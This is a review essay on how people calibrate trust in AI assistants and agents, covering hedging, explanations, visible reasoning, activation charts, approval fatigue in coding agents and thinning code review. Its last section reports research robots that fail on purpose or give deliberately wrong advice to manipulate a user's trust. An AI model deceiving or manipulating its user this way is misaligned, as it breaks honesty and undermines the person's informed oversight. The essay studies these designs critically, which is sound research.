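In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. Three groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine, while a fourth worked without AI. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had generated the answers in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. In one group, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, a random half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's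 not clear, but it seems like".

| | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No hedges** | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| **Impersonal hedges** | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| **First-person hedges** | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| **No AI** | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. People without AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

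An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. Within each group that saw hedges, people followed these shares of the AI's answers:

| | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-person** | 56.4% | 48.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| **Impersonal** | 67.2% | 52.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Both kinds of hedge mainly reduced over-reliance, but they also reduced reliance on correct answers. By the formula above, a first-person hedge helps if fewer than about 74% of the answers that carry it are correct, and an impersonal hedge helps if fewer than about 57% are. These limits are rough because they rest on uncertain estimates.

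These results still suggest that a current assistant should hedge sparingly. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and put first-person hedges on answers at random, each hedge would lower the user's expected accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. On answers with a 50% chance of being right, the same hedge would raise it by 2.7 points. Kim, Liao and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so they measured how people react to hedges but didn't test whether a model can put hedges on the answers that need them.

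First-person hedges may also have made people more careful about answers without a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges followed 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in both the group that saw impersonal hedges and the group that never saw a hedge. The researchers did not test this difference, but participants' comments suggest a possible reason. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. Someone who doubts the AI itself could also doubt its next answer, whereas someone who only thinks a question is hard might not.

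First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges), but impersonal hedges did not. The choice of pronoun could therefore matter to the dispute over what an assistant should correct. Impersonal wording may be better for an assistant that aims to correct reliance on one answer without lowering overall trust, although it had a weaker effect on accuracy than first-person wording.

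### Warmth and context

The effect of a hedge also depends on who seems to be speaking and what the listener has heard before. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *REL-A.I* with a trivia game, recruiting 50 people for each of three experiments. Players saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the AI, which earned points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which earned nothing.

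In one experiment, players met two AI agents that used the same expressions of confidence, but one began half of its replies with a greeting. On average, greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. The most effective greeting raised reliance by 2.9%.

In the same experiment, reliance differed by 30% between players who thought the greeting made the agent more competent and those who thought the opposite. This larger difference needs more caution, since the researchers did not control these perceptions and players may have judged an agent competent because they had already decided to rely on it.

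Zhou and colleagues could not tell over-reliance from justified reliance because the game hid the answers. But a greeting doesn't indicate whether an answer is right, so there is little reason to expect it to affect only one of them.

Context had clearer effects. Players relied on the AI 10% more when questions involved calculation. They relied significantly less on moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's", when the agent usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. The phrases came from older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, but the comparison concerns how people interpret words, so it may still hold for newer models.

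This finding complicates adaptation because if an assistant hedged more often with a trusting user, its moderately confident answers might sound strong by comparison, and she might rely on them more. In the medical experiment, however, people who saw first-person hedges seemed warier of plain answers too, which hints at the opposite effect. The two experiments compared different phrases, so they don't show how a user would react as an assistant changed its hedging over many conversations.

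### Matching words to confidence

A model may have useful information about its likely errors that its wording doesn't convey. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. The questions were multiple-choice and short-answer.

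One of their measures was expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and only 70% are right, the gap for that group is 20 points. The measure averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence in the answers matched the answers' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. Both models tended to be overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and people were even more overconfident. People's confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence.

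When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the new wording changed their confidence in right and wrong answers by different amounts. Lowering their confidence in every answer equally would not have produced this improvement. But the experiments measured what people believed about the answers, and people don't always reject an answer they doubt.

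### Uncertainty in finer detail

A long answer can mix nearly certain claims with others that are little more than guesses, and a single confidence figure for the whole answer doesn't show which are which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Again, half the answers were wrong.

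Each of the four groups had 48 people. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a bar with a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the argument with a figure for each step, and the last saw uncertain words shaded in red. The researchers obtained the figures for the whole answer and for the steps by prompting the model to report its uncertainty. They based the shading on the probability the model assigned to each word.

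| | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **No uncertainty shown** | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| **Whole answer** | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| **Argument steps** | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| **Individual words** | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words to mark doubt significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six points when the AI was right and by roughly six to eleven points, depending on the analysis, when it was wrong. Perhaps people took the unshaded words to be reliable. A word's probability also reflects how many ways there are to phrase a sentence, so a likely word can still belong to a false claim.

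The argument diagram barely changed agreement but reduced checking. People clicked on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. The single figure had no significant effect on agreement or checking.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, and none reduced over-reliance. The researchers deliberately kept the model's poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates to reflect what such systems produce. Better-calibrated estimates might have helped, but a display that looks like verification could still lead people to skip actual verification.

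### Warning people about bad confidence figures

Designers could tell users when an AI's confidence figures are wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with a simple decision aid, not a language model. Participants identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's suggestion and confidence and made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

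The researchers ran two experiments with 126 people each. In the second, they told participants before ten practice photographs whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed whether each practice answer was right. All participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. With the overconfident AI, the results were:

| | Not told | Told, with feedback in practice |
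|---|---|---|
| **People who recognized the overconfidence** | 26% | 74% |
| **Misuse (following wrong advice)** | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| **Disuse (rejecting right advice)** | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| **Gain in accuracy from the advice** | 7.2% | 8.0% |

The warning reduced over-reliance, but it also reduced reliance on correct advice, and the change in accuracy was not significant. People gained about 12% with the well-calibrated AI in both experiments.

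After the warning, people doubted the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the AI was no less accurate than before. They could have just corrected the figures, for example by reading 80% as about 70%. People with the underconfident AI read that such an AI is right more often than it indicates, which was a reason to follow it more. Yet their trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment, and disuse did not fall significantly.

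This is a problem for any assistant that tries to raise or lower trust by describing its own calibration, because people may conclude only that something is wrong with it. However, Li and colleagues gave the message and the practice feedback together, so their experiments can't separate their effects. They also compared people from two experiments rather than randomly assigned groups within one.

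Warnings about language models in general may have similarly broad effects. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, compared a generic disclaimer with four more specific risk messages. Across five kinds of task, people who received the specific messages were generally less comfortable relying on a language model instead of a search engine, though the difference varied in size. A mechanistic explanation had no significant effect on trust or on people's confidence in their decisions about reliance. Because these are measures of attitudes, we can't tell from them whether people got better at rejecting wrong answers or just rejected more answers overall.

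### Explanations and sources

Explanations increase reliance more consistently than they correct it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional assistant. The eight answers covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The explanations came from ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants never learned the right answers.

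The last column estimates how accurate people would be with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, if they reacted to its answers in the same way:

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy with a 95% assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| **With explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
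| **With sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| **With both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

When answers came without explanations, people followed wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. This increases over-reliance, but it would still improve decisions with a highly accurate assistant, because the main problem would then be people rejecting right answers.

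Sources reduced over-reliance without lowering reliance on right answers. Their effect differed significantly between right and wrong answers (*p* = 0.002), although the increase in reliance on right answers was not clearly significant by itself. Of the actions in these experiments, showing sources comes closest to what an adaptive assistant needs. Sources alone were best when half of the answers were wrong, but on these figures an answer with both would do better if the assistant were right more than about 57% of the time.

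Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked every time they could. When the assistant was wrong, participants were right in 37% of the cases where they clicked and 24% of those where they didn't, compared with about 20% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so the higher accuracy with clicking may reflect that careful people clicked more.

The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant, but lost trust when they checked the references. So links to bad sources could mislead the majority who never open them.

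Contradictions in an explanation also made people less likely to follow a wrong answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. People followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones (*p* = 0.002). No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would lead people to reject right answers too. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but this wouldn't help with errors that the assistant explains consistently.

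Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. An assistant that responds to doubt with a longer explanation may therefore restore trust it does not deserve.

### Visible reasoning

Many newer models can show their reasoning before or beside an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not verify a model's answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong.

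Some people notice bad reasoning, but this can lead them to reject a right answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people six factual questions with answers and reasoning from a language model. Half of the reasoning contained a deliberate flaw. In one example, the model correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning began by placing Miami in California.

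People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt, and 91% when it ended with neither. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

In the Miami example, the answer was right in both versions, so anyone who rejected it because of the flaw was under-relying. The results don't separate right and wrong answers, so they can't show that flawed reasoning or a doubtful ending corrected over-reliance. They show only that one sentence about confidence can change acceptance about as much as a factual error in the reasoning.

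People also judge reasoning partly by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. Similarly, when people don't know the right answers, they judge human advisers by whether they agree with them. Seeing a model's reasoning may also lead people to make less use of what only they know (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 2025).

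Changing the format of explanations may help people inspect a model's reasoning instead of just being reassured by it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* presented models' reasoning as interactive text, graphs and code, which significantly improved the performance of 125 participants. Sun and colleagues propose an adaptive interface that would show sources or prompt users to verify an answer when users seem confident but pay little attention to the evidence. They leave building and testing it to later work.

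### A view of internal activity

Visible reasoning is still text that the model writes. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, instead showed users measurements of a model's internal activity during a conversation. They used Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model as Srinivasan and Thomason. The measurements covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree).

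For each trait, they recorded the model's internal activity as it gave responses with the trait and responses with its opposite. The difference between the two averages gave a direction **v**. After each user message, the software took the model's current activity **a** and calculated how far it pointed in that direction:

score = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖².

The software then rescaled the scores so that people could compare the traits.

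Everyone first chatted with a model for ten minutes without a chart. In a second session, 81 people again had no chart, 85 saw one that stayed fixed, and 80 saw one that changed after every message and marked the largest shifts. Participants then rated the model on each trait, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's average scores. People who saw either chart made smaller errors than those who saw none (*d* = −0.36, a fairly small effect), and errors were smaller with the changing chart than with the fixed one (*d* = −0.32, *p* = 0.037). People without a chart also became more confident that they could predict the model, while those with one did not.

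This is the only experiment here that followed changes in a model's behaviour over an extended conversation. But the chart showed the same scores that the researchers used to mark people's judgements, which gave those who saw it an advantage. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine readings from the whole conversation, not just copy one. That is a fair point about the changing chart, but combining readings is still easier than inferring them from text.

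The experiment also measured how well people judged the chatbot's traits. It gave them no answers to accept or reject, so it didn't test whether they would follow the chatbot's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Someone might learn from a reliable sycophancy score that the assistant's agreement is weak evidence, but the experiment didn't test whether that would change which answers they accept.

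It also isn't always clear that the score should count for more than the user's judgment. One participant asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, although the model's empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers count the rating as a large error, but the participant had looked at the chart and decided to judge the chatbot by what it wrote.

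## Whether the findings apply to agents that carry out long tasks

An agent edits files, fills in forms and sends messages, so its user can judge it by its actions as well as its writing. In this respect, it resembles the table-clearing robot more than an ordinary assistant does. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action, and its user could also interrupt it at any time. The person at the table had a similar choice between letting the robot arm continue and stopping it whenever it reached for an object.

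People also seem to react to an agent's visible failures as they do to a robot's. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when very confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

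Silent defects matter more with agents because much of their work happens out of sight, whereas the robot reached for five objects in full view. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), one instruction to Claude Code led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

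### One step and the whole task

Suppose an agent carries out a task of 20 steps and has a 2% chance of making an error at each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67,

so about one task in three contains at least one error. The risk grows quickly with length:

| Steps | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| **1** | 2% |
| **10** | 18% |
| **20** | 33% |
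| **50** | 64% |
| **100** | 87% |

For 95% of the 20-step tasks to be free of errors, the agent could go wrong on only about one step in 400.

Suppose an agent gets 98% of its steps right but only 67% of its finished tasks. A user who expects those rates trusts both the steps and the finished tasks accurately. A model that represents her trust as one number, as Chen and colleagues' does, can't represent both. If it learns from single steps, it will settle near 0.98 and make the finished work look much safer than it is. If it learns from finished tasks, it will settle near 0.67 and treat the steps as if a third of them were wrong, when only one in 50 is. A person could make either mistake too. After watching 49 of 50 steps succeed, she might reasonably stop checking steps, then accept the final report without reading it.

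Real errors are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the effect in this example repeated exposure. It distinguishes this from contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, and from cascades, in which one error influences several later events. An agent that misreads a date at step 3 may then book the right hotel, flight and car for the wrong day. Someone who approves the car at step 10 would see nothing wrong with it. But agents can repair some of their own errors, for instance when a test fails, so the real risk could be lower or higher than one in three.

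Shorter runs limit the damage, and many deployed systems have short runs. The same work cites research by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of the 86 deployed systems studied ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Editing the plan and checking each action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people learn when to trust an agent if they can correct its plan before it starts and its actions as it works. The study had 248 participants and used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into an action in a simulated environment.

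The researchers assigned participants to four groups. In two, people could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan, while in the other two the agent used its own plan unchanged. One group of each kind took part in the execution. The agent proposed each action and waited for the participant to approve it, comment on it or specify a different action. In the remaining two groups, the agent carried out the plan by itself.

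Each participant did six tasks, such as setting an alarm, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, they said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

The researchers expected that involving people in each phase would improve the results and make people's trust better calibrated. The experiment supported none of their four hypotheses. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one, and each of the four groups averaged 50% or 51%. Since three of the agent's six plans were perfect, a person who trusted all six without reading them would also have scored 50%.

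The figures for the group that let the agent do everything make the problem clearer:

| Task | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| **Currency exchange** | 89% | 0% |
| **Credit card payment** | 79% | 78% |
| **Television repair** | 90% | 44% |
| **Alarm** | 94% | 95% |
| **Flights** | 87% | 98% |
| **Trip to Japan** | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the plans misled people by being clearly organised and covering most of what the task required.

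The study's measure is a little harsh. It counted everyone who trusted the credit card plan as miscalibrated because the plan was imperfect, yet the plan led to a correct result about as often as people trusted it. The currency plan, however, did not deserve trust. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent left one out because it could perform only one action per step. The plan for Japan was sound, so people were right to trust it, but they could not rely on the outcome because the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

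Seeing the agent's execution made some people more sceptical. On the currency task, 89% of this group had trusted the plan, and 52% still trusted the agent after the execution, although all of their results were wrong.

Involvement had no consistent effect on how often the agent got the task right:

| Correct results | Agent executes alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plans alone** | 54% | 53% |
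| **User can edit the plan** | 47% | 56% |

These averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%, because some people split the faulty step in two. It lowered success on the alarm task from 89–95% to 75–82%, because some people spoiled a perfect plan. Checking each action helped most on the Japan trip task, raising success from 3–6% to 22–23%.

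Most participants who could intervene did so, but they didn't know where their help was needed. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so. Being involved made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence, but it did not significantly change their ratings of trust in the agent. People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated.

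An agent that gave its user more control whenever her trust seemed high would therefore have helped with the currency exchange but done harm with the alarm. To do better, it would have needed some sign that the currency plan was faulty. He, Demartini and Gadiraju recommend fitting involvement to the task and the user, but each group in their study worked in one fixed way.

The experiment provides limited evidence about long tasks because each task needed only a few actions and nobody stood to lose real money from a failed payment. The results also can't separate the effects of risk from those of plan quality, because the three tasks with imperfect plans were the same three that people in a pilot study had rated riskier.

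### Approval requests that become routine

Users of real agents face far more requests than these participants did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone does not prove over-reliance. If 2% of an agent's steps were wrong, someone with perfect judgement would approve 98% of them. To identify over-reliance, researchers would need to know whether users reject the steps that are wrong.

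Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If a user caught ordinary errors at the same overall rate, answering an approval request at every step of the 20-step task would lower the chance of an uncorrected error only from 33% to 29%.

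The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described something similar: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

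That person was describing growing trust, but the decline could equally come from boredom or tiredness. An adaptive agent that counted every approval as a sign of trust would keep raising its estimate as the user clicked through requests she had stopped reading. She might then click through a warning in the same format without reading it.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may examine plans more closely because plans are rarer and easier to understand than a list of commands. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, just as Zheng and colleagues' participants requested changes to faultless replies. Presenting a plan also doesn't guarantee that people will examine it closely, since participants in the plan-then-execute experiment trusted most of their plans, including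 the bad ones.

### More freedom and more interruptions

In the robot experiments, people with less trust tended to step in more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a different pattern among experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

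Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong. If this is right, a robot's rule for inferring trust would wrongly rate the most experienced users as the least trusting, because they interrupt more.

Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. An adaptive agent would have to distinguish these reasons before treating an interruption as a sign of distrust.

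The figures don't prove that experience itself changes people. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the agent, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Since manual approval was the default, some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they had wanted all along.

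Harder tasks also seem to get less supervision. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Agents partly compensate by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

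Claude Code stops to ask questions, much like the robot of Mangalindan and colleagues, which chose between attempting a task and asking for help. The robot's choice depended partly on its supervisor's trust, whereas Anthropic attributes Claude Code's questions to the agent's uncertainty about the task. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Almost all of this study's evidence on supervision comes from programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects that users may be slower to let agents work alone in fields such as law and medicine, where checking the work can take as much expertise as doing it.

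### Errors that come to light late

Even in programming, people often judge an agent's work by the wrong evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Showing people everything the agent did doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking a computer-using agent missed small but important errors in a detailed list of its steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

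An error that stays hidden for weeks can badly distort an estimate of trust. Suppose an agent puts the same wrong figure in a report every working day, and nobody notices until it has produced 60 reports. If both parameters of Guo and Yang's Beta model start at 5 and each report adds 1 to the success parameter, the model's estimate of the user's trust would be 65/70, or 0.93. If she had recognised every error, the reports would have counted as failures and the estimate would be 5/70, or 0.07. When she discovers the mistake, the model cannot change the 60 recorded successes to failures. A designer could add a rule for revising the record, but the revised estimate would still come after the reports had gone out.

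By then the consequences may also be impossible to undo. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but can't recall an email that a customer has read. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, but a long task contains many actions.

The largest set of field data on agents' errors comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. Output, measured in monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 between early 2025 and April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI adoption and use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5, and they can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

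The share of changes that reversed earlier work did not rise. Human review, meanwhile, became much thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by at least one person** | 89% | 68% |
| **Reviewed with a written comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Reviewed automatically** | 19% | 84% |

The developers checked less and the quality of the code did not visibly suffer, so their trust may have been well founded. The data count against a sudden collapse in quality. But a reversal happens only after somebody finds a problem, so a company with many undiscovered defects could have the same reversal rate as one with few. He, Agarwal and colleagues caution that their measures miss such defects, as well as incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

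It is also unclear whether trust caused the less thorough review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so people may have approved changes without comment because they had no time to do more. Among changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. One would not expect this if reviewers trusted AI-written code more.

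*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a broader data set of 224 organisations, and its results are less reassuring. People in these organisations typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes, so reviewers have been paying less attention to code in general.

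Developers can misjudge whether an AI is helping them. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. They had greatly overestimated how much the tools would speed them up (METR, 2026).

That result is now out of date. In a later experiment that began in August 2025, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. A developer who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI saved her time may have been right a year later. Her trust would have become more accurate because the tools improved, even if she never learned of her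 earlier mistake.

### Agents that adapt to their users

No published experiment appears to have tested an agent that estimates its user's trust, compares it with its own reliability and changes its behaviour to correct the difference. Some agents adapt to other things. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared agents that acted on a person's behalf, for instance in a group discussion. One always asked for confirmation, another never did, and a third asked only when it detected information that might be sensitive. Personalisation made people more worried about privacy and less trusting, but both effects were weaker with the third agent. That agent adapted to the risk of the action rather than to the user's trust, so it would have treated trusting and doubtful users alike.

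The closest thing to a trust-adaptive agent is one that predicts when its user will intervene. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as they each completed 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help. Like Chen and colleagues, they describe the collaboration as a partially observable Markov decision process, but they estimate the probability that the user will intervene at the next step, not the user's trust. They base this estimate on the screen, the agent's proposed action and everything that has happened so far.

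People differed in how they shared control. Some rarely intervened, while others took over late and finished the task themselves. A third group alternated with the agent throughout, and a fourth made brief corrections early and then handed control back. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict interventions, sometimes using separate models for different styles. The training improved the models' predictions by 61% to 63%. When the researchers built the predictions into a working agent, users rated it 36.8% more useful.

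This is encouraging evidence that an agent can learn about the person supervising it and use what it learns during a real task. But people stepped in for several reasons, including to state a preference they hadn't mentioned or to get past a menu the agent couldn't operate, so a predicted intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the person doubts the agent. Usefulness ratings also don't show whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes.

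The design has a more basic weakness in dealing with over-reliance, because it learns when people do intervene, which may not be when they should. If a user is likely to overlook a wrong date, the model will correctly predict that she won't step in, and the agent will continue with the booking. Fukuchi and Yamada's Pred-RC avoids this by comparing its prediction of what the person will do with the AI's chance of being right. An agent could make the same comparison at every step and ask for help when an error is likely and the user is unlikely to notice it. To do this, it would need a good estimate of its chance of error at each step, including errors carried over from earlier steps.

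## Whether a system should raise or lower a user's trust on purpose

An agent that asks for help at a risky step gives its user true information. Under Chen and colleagues' planner, a table-clearing robot uses a less honest method to get an over-trusting person to step in. It drops water bottles on purpose so that the person will pick up the wine glass themselves.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues computed this version of the robot's policy from their fitted model of trust and tested it only in simulation. They gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, let it fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot reaches for the fish can first. If the simulated person lets it continue, the planner infers that her trust is high, and the robot deliberately drops the bottles before it reaches for the glass. If she takes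 the can herself, the planner infers that her trust is already low, and the robot doesn't fail on purpose.

The payoffs explain this policy. When the person lets the robot try the glass, the team can expect

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points,

compared with 0 if she takes it. Dropping three bottles gives up only 0.9 points, so it pays if it makes her at least 12 percentage points less likely to let the robot try the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to make her 38 points less likely.

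The mean reward over 10,000 simulated runs was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximized trust. This statistically significant difference shows that maximizing trust can hurt a team. It is weaker support for deliberate failure, because a person who cleared the whole table herself would have scored 0. The robot arm couldn't speak. If it could have warned her about the glass, as an assistant can warn a user, and she had taken only the glass, the team would have earned 2.9 points.

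Losey and Sadigh (2019) tested a related policy on people in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*. Ten volunteers each balanced a simulated pendulum together with a virtual robot. In one condition the robot always helped, and in the other it began by pushing the pendulum off balance so that the person would take over. People did more of the balancing in the second condition, as intended, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They also wrongly concluded that keeping it upright was not the robot's goal. Losey and Sadigh see a use for such robots in rehabilitation, where patients may let a machine do too much.

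### Reverse psychology

A planner can also gain by giving bad advice. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear protective gear. She follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust, and otherwise does the opposite. If her trust is 0.2 and gear is the better choice, she wears it 20% of the time when the robot recommends it and 80% of the time when the robot recommends against it.

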